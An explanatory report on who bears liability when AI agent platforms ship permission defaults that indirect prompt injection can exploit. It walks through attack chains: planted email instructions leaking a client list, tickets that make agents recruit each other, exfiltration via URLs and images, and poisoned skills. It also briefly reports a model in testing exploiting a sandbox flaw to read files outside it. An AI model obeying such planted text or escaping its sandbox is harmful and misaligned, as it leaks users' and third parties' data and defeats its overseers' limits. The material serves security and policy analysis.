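# Who should bear liability when AI agent platforms ship permission defaults that prompt injection can exploit

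## What is an injection-prone permission default, and how does it leak data?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks on other computer systems. It might sort a mailbox, edit files, fill in web forms or update a customer database, often without a person watching each step. An agent usually consists of a model, external tools, external data sources, a memory and a planning workflow, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a May 2026 guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

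An agent platform is the company that supplies such a product and sets its initial permissions. Many platforms sell agents that run on a model another company trained. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 products for automating business workflows. Almost all ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models.

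A permission default sets what an agent may do if nobody changes a setting: which data it can read, which tools it can call, where it can send data, and which actions need a person's approval. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares these permissions with the ones a phone app requests before it can use the camera or contacts. The list is longer for an agent and includes reading and writing files, running commands, using the network, sending messages, using stored passwords and calling other tools. A well-designed system would prevent a weather tool from reading private email, because the tool doesn't need it.

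Approval is the hardest of these permissions to determine. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found no permission settings in ChatGPT's agent mode, which drives a remote browser. Anthropic's Claude chatbot offered three settings for each Gmail permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". However, Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking while "Needs approval" was on, and they reproduced this at least three times. The wording of a settings page is therefore weak evidence of what an agent may do, and a default should be judged by how the software behaves when the customer leaves it alone.

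### The email assistant

In a hypothetical case, a platform sells an email assistant to 100,000 small firms at $240 a year each, earning $24 million a year. By default, the assistant can read the whole mailbox and send email to any address without approval. One firm connects it and keeps the default settings. A stranger then emails the firm a message containing instructions for the assistant, which follows them and sends the stranger the firm's client list.

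The data leaked without anyone stealing a password or anyone at the firm clicking on anything suspicious. The elements of this scenario are realistic. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners cite an email assistant with write access to any inbox as an example of overly broad permissions. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails that target AI assistants as well as the people they work for.

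### From planted email to leaked list

The attack is an indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content the agent reads make it act against its user's interest. It is called indirect because the attacker has no access to the AI system and only writes something that the system will later process.

A leak can start with an ordinary request, such as an employee asking the assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The assistant fetches the new messages through a connector, which links an agent to a mailbox or other service. The platform's software then places their text in the model's context, the text the model works on at one time. The context now holds the platform's instructions, the employee's request and a stranger's email, one after another.

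A language model has no reliable way to separate instructions from data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 piece by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can properly fix SQL injection because a database distinguishes commands from data, which lets them pass it a visitor's text in a form that it will never execute. A language model instead predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions in emails, or mark the emails as data, but these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever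 fully eliminate the problem.

Suppose the model follows the planted instructions. It can't send anything by itself, so it produces two tool calls, which are structured requests that the platform's software carries out. The first finds the client list, and the second emails it to an outside address. Ordinary software, with no language model in it, could refuse the second call or hold it until the employee confirms, but the assistant's permission default lets both through. The mail server accepts the message because it comes from the firm's account with valid credentials. The logs record a routine action by a trusted program, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn can delay detection, so the firm may first hear of the leak from a client.

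The success rate of planted instructions has changed a good deal. Willison's running record, *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*, describes a 2026 challenge in which about 6,000 emailed attempts failed to extract a secret from an assistant. It also describes a July 2026 evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in a coding agent. However, researchers found new vulnerabilities that summer, which the record also covers, and Willison still advises against any deployment in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

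Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that the gap will never close entirely. An email can be dangerous just by stating a falsehood, such as that a department head has approved a refund, without containing anything that looks like a command. Paying would be right if the claim were true, and the agent often can't check. A rule strict enough to block every such claim would also block the honest ones. In their test on an email assistant, fixed attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time, while an automated attacker that kept adjusting the context it supplied succeeded 96.7% of the time. Their experiments used older models than the July evaluation did, so the 96.7% figure probably overstates the danger from today's best models. The argument is informal, but it doesn't depend on the model. It concerns fixed rules for an agent that must act on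 what outsiders write, so it doesn't apply to an agent that cannot send anything to a stranger, though such an agent is less useful. An attacker who can email 100,000 firms at almost no cost per email can also tolerate a low success rate.

### Three conditions for a leak

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three things an agent must have for a prompt injection to leak data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Without private data, there is nothing worth stealing; without untrusted content, the attacker has nowhere to plant instructions; and without external communication, the agent can't send the data out. A permission default is injection-prone when it provides all three before the customer changes any settings.

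The email assistant meets this definition. Its mailbox contains both private data and untrusted content, since it holds the firm's correspondence and anyone can send mail to it. The assistant can also send data out by email. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, the task often requires one of the conditions, so the designer has to remove a different one. An email assistant has to read email to be useful, so the practical condition to remove is its ability to send data out. Willison writes that when researchers have reported leaks, vendors have usually fixed them by blocking the ways data can be sent out.

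Restricting what an agent can send is not enough to stop leaks, because the agent can also pass data out by requesting a web page whose address contains the stolen text, by loading an image, or by showing a link that the user then clicks. Closing every such route would prevent leaks by removing one of the three conditions they require, but an injected agent could still delete mail or alter records.

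The conditions don't have to come from one supplier, either. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents they studied support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for attaching tools. A firm might add a mailbox connector from one maker and a web tool from another, each tolerable alone, and create a combination that neither maker planned. The platform can then fairly say that the customer created the dangerous combination, but it can't say this about the email assistant, which came with all three conditions in place.

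### The confused deputy

Computer scientists called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its engineers had given a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A customer who had learned the file's name told the compiler to write debugging output to it. The operating system checked only the compiler's permissions, so it allowed the compiler to overwrite the billing data.

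The compiler was the confused deputy, a trusted program that someone with fewer rights misuses to do what they could not do directly. It held authority from both the company and the customer and had no way to keep the two apart. The email assistant likewise holds the firm's authority over the mailbox and uses it on behalf of a stranger whose only right was to send the firm a message.

Hardy asks who is to blame, which bears on liability. The code for the debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it, but became wrong when the engineers later gave the compiler the extra permission. On this view, the fault lies in the grant of authority, and looking for a faulty line of code won't reveal it. A permission default is the same kind of grant.

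Hardy's remedy was to attach each permission to the specific file the program was using, so that the compiler could no longer apply the company's rights to the customer's request. David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" and that designers must limit the damage instead. He passes on a rule from an online exchange between Willison and another developer that a model's privileges should drop to those of whichever party's text it is processing. A stranger can't search the firm's files, so an assistant shouldn't be able to search them while reading a stranger's email, but the email assistant's default allows it.

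### The parties

Seven parties are involved, though one company or person can fill more than one role. In a two-person firm, for example, the owner who connects the assistant is probably also its main user.

| Party | Role | In the email example |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the language model | The company whose model processes the mail |
| Agent platform | Supplies the agent and sets its permission defaults | The seller of the assistant |
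| Connector maker | Writes the component that links the agent to a service | Whoever wrote the mailbox link, possibly the platform |
| Deployer | Connects the agent to its own systems and data | The small firm |
| User | Gives the agent its tasks | The employee who wanted a summary |
| Third-party victim | Loses data without ever having dealt with the platform | A client on the leaked list |
| Attacker | Plants the instructions | The stranger |

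The attacker is the obvious wrongdoer, but victims of online attacks often cannot find the attacker or collect any money, so the dispute is left to the other parties. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent that a business builds on a workflow platform as a joint product of the business and the platform. The platform cannot foresee every use, the business cannot inspect the model, and no single company is clearly responsible for the result. That is a fair description of the agent as a whole, but it fits the permission default less well, because one company chose the email assistant's default, knew exactly what it allowed, and shipped it unchanged to 100,000 customers.

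### Negligence, strict liability and design defect

A tort is an act or omission that causes harm for which the law gives a remedy, usually money. American tort law is mostly state law that judges have built case by case, so the answer to a new question can differ by state.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) sets out what a plaintiff must ordinarily prove. A client on the leaked list who sued the platform would have to show that the platform owed the client a duty, that it carelessly breached that duty (here, by letting the assistant send anywhere without approval), and that the breach caused an injury the law recognises. The injury may be a problem, because courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for purely financial loss. To prove causation, the client would have to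 show that the leak would not have happened without the breach and that the connection was direct enough, which typically means that the platform could reasonably have anticipated the harm. Although a criminal's act stands between the default and the leak, the platform would struggle to call the attack unforeseeable, because several governments' security agencies have warned about prompt injection by email.

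Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not the defendant was careless. Its best-known form is products liability. According to the Congressional Research Service, the plaintiff generally has to prove that a commercial seller of that type of product sold it, that it was defective at the time of sale, and that the defect caused an injury. One reason courts give for the rule is that a business can often bear the loss, or insure against it, more easily than the person it injured. For the client, strict liability removes the argument about how careful the platform was, but raises the questions of whether a software subscription is a product and whether a permission default can be a defect.

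A design defect is a flaw in a product's plan, present in every unit, that makes the product legally unsafe. The usual definition comes from section 2 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body whose work courts often follow. The text in Open Casebook separates design defects from manufacturing defects, in which a product departs from its intended design, and from inadequate instructions or warnings. The assistant in the example worked as the platform intended, so the complaint is about its design and perhaps also about missing warnings. A bug that made one firm's copy of the assistant ignore its restrictions would resemble a manufacturing defect.

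Under section 2, a design is defective when a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks. Here the alternative might be the same assistant with an approval prompt, which asks a person to confirm before the assistant writes to an address the firm has never used. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter in an open law-school casebook, explains that part of the controversy among lawyers is that section 2 appears to require the plaintiff to prove an alternative design, when it could instead be one kind of evidence among others. If a court requires this proof, the client would need to show, probably through an expert, that a workable safer assistant was possible when the platform sold this one.

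## What defaults have agent platforms shipped, and what happened?

The email assistant is hypothetical, but since early 2025 researchers have reported similar problems in products that companies use every day. Some arise from a code flaw that defeats the platform's protections, some from software that works as intended but has a permissive design, and some from a customer removing a restriction that the product shipped with. The cause matters for liability because a platform can more plausibly blame a customer who switched off a protection than one harmed by a flaw in the platform's own code. Several of the cases fit more than one of these descriptions, and the parties to a lawsuit would probably fight over which one applies.

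### Permissive defaults

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle IT support tickets and other internal requests. Its Now Assist agents can recruit one another when one can't finish a task alone. In 2025 Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at AppOmni, found that three defaults made this possible. Both language models a customer could choose supported the feature, agents published to the same channel automatically joined one team, and every published agent was visible to its teammates.

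Costello then created an account that could file tickets but couldn't read other people's, and used it to file a ticket containing planted instructions. When an administrator asked a harmless ticket-sorting agent to process it, that agent recruited a second one that could edit records. The second agent read a ticket that the attacker had no right to see and copied its contents into the attacker's own. In other tests, agents emailed data out and gave an attacker's account administrator rights. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. This is the confused deputy again, because the agents ran with the rights of the administrator who started the task rather than those of the person who wrote the ticket.

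ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. The three defaults were still in place when AppOmni published its findings. The attack also needed the agents' tools to run without supervision, which administrators can set for each tool. ServiceNow could therefore argue that its defaults were only part of the cause. AppOmni has a reason to stress the danger because it sells a product that monitors these agents, but ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour.

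Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, ships with Workspace Trust turned off, according to Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (2025). When turned on, this feature asks developers whether they trust a new folder before anything in it can run. With it off, a stranger's project can include a task that runs as soon as the developer opens the folder, with access to any cloud keys and tokens on the machine. This isn't a prompt injection, because no language model has to read anything, but it also depends on a permissive default that the company chose.

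Cursor replied that users could turn the feature on and that it would publish new security guidance. A year later, the feature was still off by default. As of September 2026, Cursor's *Agent Security* documentation says that the restricted mode "breaks AI features" and advises developers to open untrusted projects in a basic text editor.

Cursor's other defaults are much stricter. The agent needs approval for each terminal command and each call to a connected third-party tool, and it can't make arbitrary network requests, although it can edit most project files without asking. Because these defaults vary, judging them as a whole would be of little use in a lawsuit, which would concern the one setting that allowed the harm.

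OpenClaw, an open-source assistant created by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, gives its agent more freedom. People run it themselves and connect it to their email, calendars and chat apps. According to OpenClaw's May 2026 documentation, the agent can by default run commands on its host computer without asking for approval. The developers call this "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself", because one trusted person operates each installation. That reasoning doesn't account for the strangers who write the web pages and messages that the agent reads.

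The research organisation MITRE (2026) investigated four OpenClaw cases from January and February 2026. In one, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that a malicious web page could make the agent run a command without approval. The command planted instructions that persisted in the agent's future sessions, and an attacker could then keep sending the agent orders from a remote server. In another, researchers hid instructions in a "skill", an add-on that users share through a public registry. They exploited weaknesses in the registry to push the skill past 4,000 downloads within an hour, which made it look trustworthy.

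OpenClaw's developers advise users to start with the smallest access that works and widen it later, and they publish a stricter configuration that forbids commands altogether. The default they ship instead starts with broad access. By October 2026, OpenClaw's *Security* described the defaults as conservative. This was partly justified, because on most chat channels a stranger who messages the agent gets a pairing code and the agent doesn't process the message. But an agent with the messaging tool could still send messages across conversations and chat services by default, so data could leak that way.

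The broadest set of vendor replies comes from research on coding agents that the security engineer Aonan Guan published in April 2026, with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes the attack on three agents that run in GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs on a code repository: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Each agent read text from outsiders in the same environment where it could run commands and access secret keys, so text planted in a title or comment could make it reveal those keys through GitHub itself. Two of the agents started automatically, while Copilot started only after the victim assigned it the attacker's issue.

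All three companies confirmed the findings and paid the researchers. Anthropic rated the problem critical, paid $100 and blocked one tool. Google paid $1,337 and added protective wording to the agent's instructions. GitHub paid $500 and classified the problem as a known architectural limitation. Guan objected that Anthropic should have given a security reviewer only the tools it needs, and that Google's agent had the same capabilities as before. He thinks the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle with a new payload, though he didn't attempt a full bypass of the fix. If he is right, Anthropic and Google responded to the specific attack but left the default permissions broad.

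### Flaws in code

The best-known case is probably EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a company's email and other Microsoft services. Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* how an outsider could extract data with a single email, without the recipient clicking on anything. The attack had to defeat several protections in turn, including a classifier meant to catch planted instructions and a filter meant to remove links.

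Aim Labs researchers told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw's severity score was 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers didn't have to do anything to fix it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

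EchoLeak counts as a flaw in code because Microsoft had built filters against this kind of attack, the filters failed, and Microsoft fixed them. The default also contributed, and Windows Central blamed it in the headline *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Copilot placed a stranger's email in the same context as a company's private data, which was the only reason it needed the filters. A plaintiff could plead either that the filters were faulty or that Microsoft shouldn't have relied on filters.

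Meta's personal agent, Muse, ran into security problems soon after its release. On 8 September 2026, *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, by Meta Superintelligence Labs vice president Sheasha (2026), explained how the agent works so that readers could judge how far to trust it. Two weeks later, *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a flaw that Meta knew about but had neither patched nor commented on. In November, *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a chain of flaws that could let one malicious web page reach a user's private chats. Prompt injection can have a similar result, but ordinary software flaws can produce it without any planted instruction, so the November case is better evidence about bugs than about permission defaults.

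### Settings that customers changed

GitHub offers a connector that lets an agent work with the code and discussions in a user's GitHub account. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) reports that in May 2025 an attacker could plant instructions in an issue, a kind of bug report, on one of the user's public projects. When the user asked the agent to review the open issues, it copied information from private projects into the public one. In the demonstration, that information included the names of private projects, a plan to move to South America and a salary.

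The agent ran in Claude Desktop, Anthropic's app, which by default asked the user to confirm each tool call. Invariant Labs researchers observed that many users chose "Always Allow" instead and stopped watching. In those cases the user removed the protection, but Anthropic supplied the option, and approval fatigue makes its use easy to predict. The connector also had broad access from the start. It works with the user's own credentials and can open every project the user can, unless the user creates narrower credentials for it.

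Invariant Labs found no flaw in the connector's code and concluded that GitHub couldn't solve the problem alone. That August, GitHub (2025) added a partial protection, free to all customers, that scans data moving to and from public projects and blocks any passwords or keys it finds. It probably wouldn't have blocked the leak in the demonstration, which exposed a salary.

OpenClaw's exposed installations are a much larger example. Each installation has a control panel, a web page from which its owner runs the agent. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, reports that anyone could reach 21,639 of these panels over the internet on 31 January 2026, up from around 1,000 less than a week earlier. Bitsight's *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reports more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February. A third count, by SecurityScorecard researchers, found 28,663 internet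 addresses in 76 countries (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

These counts use different units and periods, so they can't be read as a trend. They also overstate how many agents a stranger could control, because most of the panels Censys saw still required an access token. But a token doesn't help much if the software behind it is vulnerable, and SecurityScorecard judged that an attacker could remotely run code on 12,812 installations.

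It is less clear who exposed these panels. Censys reports that OpenClaw accepts only local connections by default and that its documentation recommended an encrypted tunnel for remote use, which would mean the owners had changed something. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenClaw was open to all networks by default. According to the project's October 2026 documentation, ordinary installations accept only local connections by default, but container images, which are ready-made packages of the software and its settings, accept outside connections. If that was also true in January, the two reports could both be right about different installations. An owner who had opened a panel would then be in a different legal position from one who had left the default settings alone, even if their exposed panels were identical.

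### Demonstrations and real victims

Most of these cases are demonstrations. Costello and Invariant Labs set up the data that they extracted, and Microsoft reported no exploitation of EchoLeak.

Two cases exposed real people's data, and neither required an indirect prompt injection. MITRE reports that in January 2026 a security researcher found hundreds of exposed OpenClaw panels and could read the credentials for services their owners had connected. In October, *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* (Washenko, 2026) reported that researchers had accessed 6,800 shared conversations with Muse, some of which included internal company documents. Meta suspended the sharing feature. SecurityScorecard's researchers also linked 549 exposed OpenClaw installations to earlier breaches at the same addresses, but this doesn't show that OpenClaw caused those breaches.

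None of the reports on the injection attacks identifies a victim who lost data. This is weak evidence that such losses are rare, because leaks can go unnoticed and a company that discovers one has reasons to keep it quiet. MITRE also lists extracting data through an agent's tools as "realized", meaning that attackers have used the technique outside the laboratory, though it doesn't link this to a particular victim. The demonstrations are good evidence of what the defaults allowed, but they don't measure the harm, which a plaintiff would have to prove.

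### Do vendors call this "expected behaviour"?

Security researchers sometimes complain that vendors dismiss these findings as expected behaviour. In the ServiceNow case, Costello himself used that phrase, in a comment quoted by The Hacker News (2025). He reported that ServiceNow considered the behaviour intended, which means much the same thing.

GitHub pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, but its November 2026 bug bounty rules exclude reports that show only that outside text can steer Copilot. It may accept a report if the injection leads to something more, such as exposing another repository's data or taking an action without a required confirmation. For the connector, it asks for proof that the server itself returned data or took an action that the user's credentials didn't allow. The Invariant Labs leak would fail that test because the user's credentials covered the private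 projects.

OpenClaw's developers take a similar position. They list attacks that rely on prompt injection alone under "Not vulnerabilities by design", and they usually close reports of prompt injection unless the attack also bypasses a sandbox, an access policy or a login.

Vendors have used the same reasoning in replies to individual reports. In February 2026 the security company PromptArmor reported that GitHub's command-line agent could download and run malicious software. GitHub validated the finding and closed the report a day later as a known issue without significant security risk, adding that it might make the feature stricter in future. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* records the vendor's view that the attack wasn't a security issue because Workspace Trust should stop it. That is a fair answer for an editor that ships with Workspace Trust on, but Cursor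 couldn't give it because it shipped with the feature off.

Other responses from vendors contradict the complaint. Microsoft patched EchoLeak, and Anthropic rated Guan's finding critical. GitHub called the same finding a known limitation but still paid a bounty for it.

Whether vendors accept a report seems to depend mainly on whether the agent crossed a limit they had set. They generally reject reports of harm that an agent did with permissions it already had. So the more a default allows, the fewer findings count as vulnerabilities. If an injected Cursor agent ran a terminal command without approval under the default settings, Cursor would have a bug to fix, because the agent would have escaped a restriction. An injected OpenClaw agent could do the same without breaking any rule, since OpenClaw's default did not require approval.

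Vendors draw the line there because any agent that reads outside text can be influenced by it, and without some threshold they would keep receiving reports of the same weakness. A bounty policy determines what a company pays researchers, and it wouldn't bind a court deciding whether to compensate a victim. These replies could even help a plaintiff, because a vendor that denies a bug by calling the behaviour intended also concedes that it knew about the behaviour and chose it.

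### Safety documentation

Customers could protect themselves better if platforms told them how their agents had performed in tests, but few do. In the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues found that 25 of the 30 agents had no published internal safety test results, and 23 had no information about third-party testing. A small firm comparing two email assistants usually couldn't tell which one resists planted instructions better.

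Platforms are often more open about the defaults themselves. Cursor and OpenClaw both publish theirs, including the permissive ones, and explain how to tighten them. This helps customers who know which setting to look for. It helps ServiceNow's customers less, even though new documentation was the main remedy they got. AppOmni found that users often don't realise their agents share a team, and that most administrators don't know about the components that let agents recruit one another, so they would have little reason to look up the relevant settings.

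## Could platforms ship safer defaults, and what would they cost?

Customers can't change a setting they don't know about, so the platform's liability depends largely on whether it could have chosen a safer default. Someone suing over the leaked client list would probably have to identify a safer assistant the platform could have sold. The platform would answer that the safer version does less or takes longer to use. Engineers have measured how often attacks succeed and how people respond when an agent asks for permission, but they have much less data on how much each safeguard reduces the useful work an agent can do.

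*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides safeguards into deterministic and probabilistic controls. A deterministic control is an ordinary software rule, such as a list of addresses the agent may write to, and it holds even when an attacker has fooled the model. A probabilistic control, such as a classifier that looks for planted instructions, works most of the time. The Forum advises against relying on detection alone. It acknowledges that restrictions make agents less convenient but gives no figures.

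### Narrower access

The simplest change is to limit the data an agent can access, so that it has less to leak. Some developers let users grant access to a tool for a single task, or just once, and some offer a "logged out" mode in which the agent works without the user's credentials. The platform in the email example could give the assistant only the past week's mail by default and have it request more when a task requires it. These measures apply least privilege, the principle that a program should get only the access its task needs.

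Safer defaults would hinder recurring work, which is much of what people want agents for. The Forum's example is an agent that updates a calendar every day from the inbox. If its permission expired after each task, the user would have to grant it again every morning. Narrower access also doesn't protect the data an agent can still reach. If someone at the firm emailed the client list to a colleague on Monday, an assistant limited to the past week's mail could still leak it on Wednesday.

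### Limits on sending

The platform could instead let the assistant read everything and write drafts, but leave sending to the employee. Planted text could still distort a draft, and the employee might send it without reading it, but the assistant could no longer email the client list to a stranger on its own. The firm would lose unattended replies, and employees would have to click to send each message. Those are small drawbacks for a firm that bought the assistant to summarise its mail.

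A looser default would let the assistant write freely to addresses the firm has used before and hold everything else for approval. The Forum suggests a similar rule, which allows outbound email only to approved recipients. Suppose the assistant writes to two new addresses each working day. If each check takes five seconds, approval takes the firm about 42 minutes a year. At $30 an hour, that time is worth $21, compared with a subscription of $240. At thirty seconds, which is closer to the time it takes to read a message properly, approval takes about four hours a year, worth $125. The inputs are guesses, but the cost clearly depends on how many new addresses the firm writes to and how carefully it checks. A sales team that writes to strangers all day would find this default close to useless.

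Coding agents can have similar limits. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier that reviews the agent's actions initially trusts only the code repository the user is working in, and treats data sent anywhere else as a possible leak. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later check on whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted, since the same upload can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes. Because a language model applies these rules, they are less certain to hold than a fixed list would be.

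Platforms need a separate limit on web requests because attackers can make up addresses to carry stolen text. Some developers now block these addresses by stopping agents from automatically fetching any address that isn't already publicly indexed.

None of these limits stops a leak through a destination the agent is allowed to use. In the GitHub demonstration, the agent copied private information into the user's own public project. Similarly, if an attacker takes over a regular client's mailbox, the agent can send data there because the address is already on the firm's approved list.

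### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files a program can open and which networks it can reach. It suits coding agents, which run commands that nobody can list in advance. An agent hijacked by prompt injection can damage only what is inside the sandbox, and it can't send anything out without network access.

Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance. Someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Sandboxes can also have vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers tests of its September models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, reports that an outside tester saw a model exploit one to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

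A sandbox would do little to protect the email assistant. The assistant needs both the client list and the ability to send mail, so both would be inside the sandbox.

### Approval prompts

With an approval prompt, the agent keeps all its abilities, and a person checks its risky actions. A plaintiff would probably propose this alternative first, because several products already ship with it. But the evidence on how people use approval prompts is discouraging.

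Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, then put the figure at 97% in August 2026. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users' settings are better evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to confirm frequent prompts without reading them. Among active users of the command-line version, 62% had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

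Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%), and testers refused only 6 commands that it would have allowed.

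The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than at work. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to look for this result, since it was about to replace the prompts. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that more careful users would probably narrow it rather than reverse it.

It is less clear how far the result applies to the email assistant. A terminal command can be hard to read, whereas a prompt to approve sending the client list to an unknown address is in plain words and would appear perhaps twice a day. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people engage with rarer and more meaningful questions, although many may have rejected a plan because they wanted the work done differently, not because they saw a danger.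 But even early in a session, testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so showing fewer prompts won't be enough by itself. The wording of the prompt and the information it shows probably matter too.

Prompts also take up more of users' time than the number of clicks suggests. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that under the company's earlier default, users couldn't start a large task and walk away. Since 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have run in "auto mode" by default. The classifier reviews actions, and the user sees a prompt mainly when the agent gets stuck. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps on those plans. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more proposed code changes, though they may have differed from other customers in other ways.

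A platform that removed its approval prompts could therefore argue that it had made the product safer, and some evidence would support this for coding agents. But the argument works only if something else, such as a classifier, checks the agent's actions. The email assistant in the example has neither a prompt nor a classifier.

### Trained models and classifiers

Developers also train models to ignore planted instructions, and this defense has the best measurements. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini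 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more robust.

Unlike most real attackers, participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Participants also had to conceal the attack, which matters for any default that relies on users noticing problems afterwards. Most agents log their actions, but the logs are so long and complex that few users could spot an attack in them.

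Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, has since built a benchmark from attacks that worked on several models. Anthropic reports that single attacks from the benchmark succeeded 0.1% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1, and that an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time. With 15 tries, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from any other developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. Many platforms rent their models, so switching suppliers is a feasible safer design for them, with published test results, though it might cost more per task.

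These numbers go out of date quickly. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 had a failure rate of 2.0% at its release when attackers had 15 tries. By September the rate was 4.8%, after Gray Swan updated the benchmark and Anthropic added new scenarios and 670 new attacks to its own report. A platform that cites a benchmark in court should expect questions about when it was last updated.

Results also depend on how an agent works. VentureBeat reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in one coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. In September, attackers with 200 attempts per scenario succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 2 of 14 computer-use scenarios. The attackers and scenarios may have changed between the tests, but the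 improvement is probably real. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests of its GPT-5.6 models, indirect attacks succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, succeeded against the largest model about 0.05% of the time.

Platforms can add classifiers around the model. Anthropic uses one set to scan what the agent reads for planted instructions and another to review what the agent is about to do. The reviewing classifiers don't receive the web pages and emails the agent has read, so text planted in them can't influence the review directly. The table gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded with and without added safeguards. The GPT-5.6 Sol figures come from tests in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that Anthropic commissioned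 from Trajectory Labs.

| Model and setting | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, coding | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, web browsing | 2.64% | 0% |

The rows aren't comparable because the attackers differed. The two coding rows come from an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, and it made 200 attempts at each. Anthropic regards this as a stress test rather than a realistic threat. Within each row, though, the safeguards stopped most of the attacks that succeeded without them.

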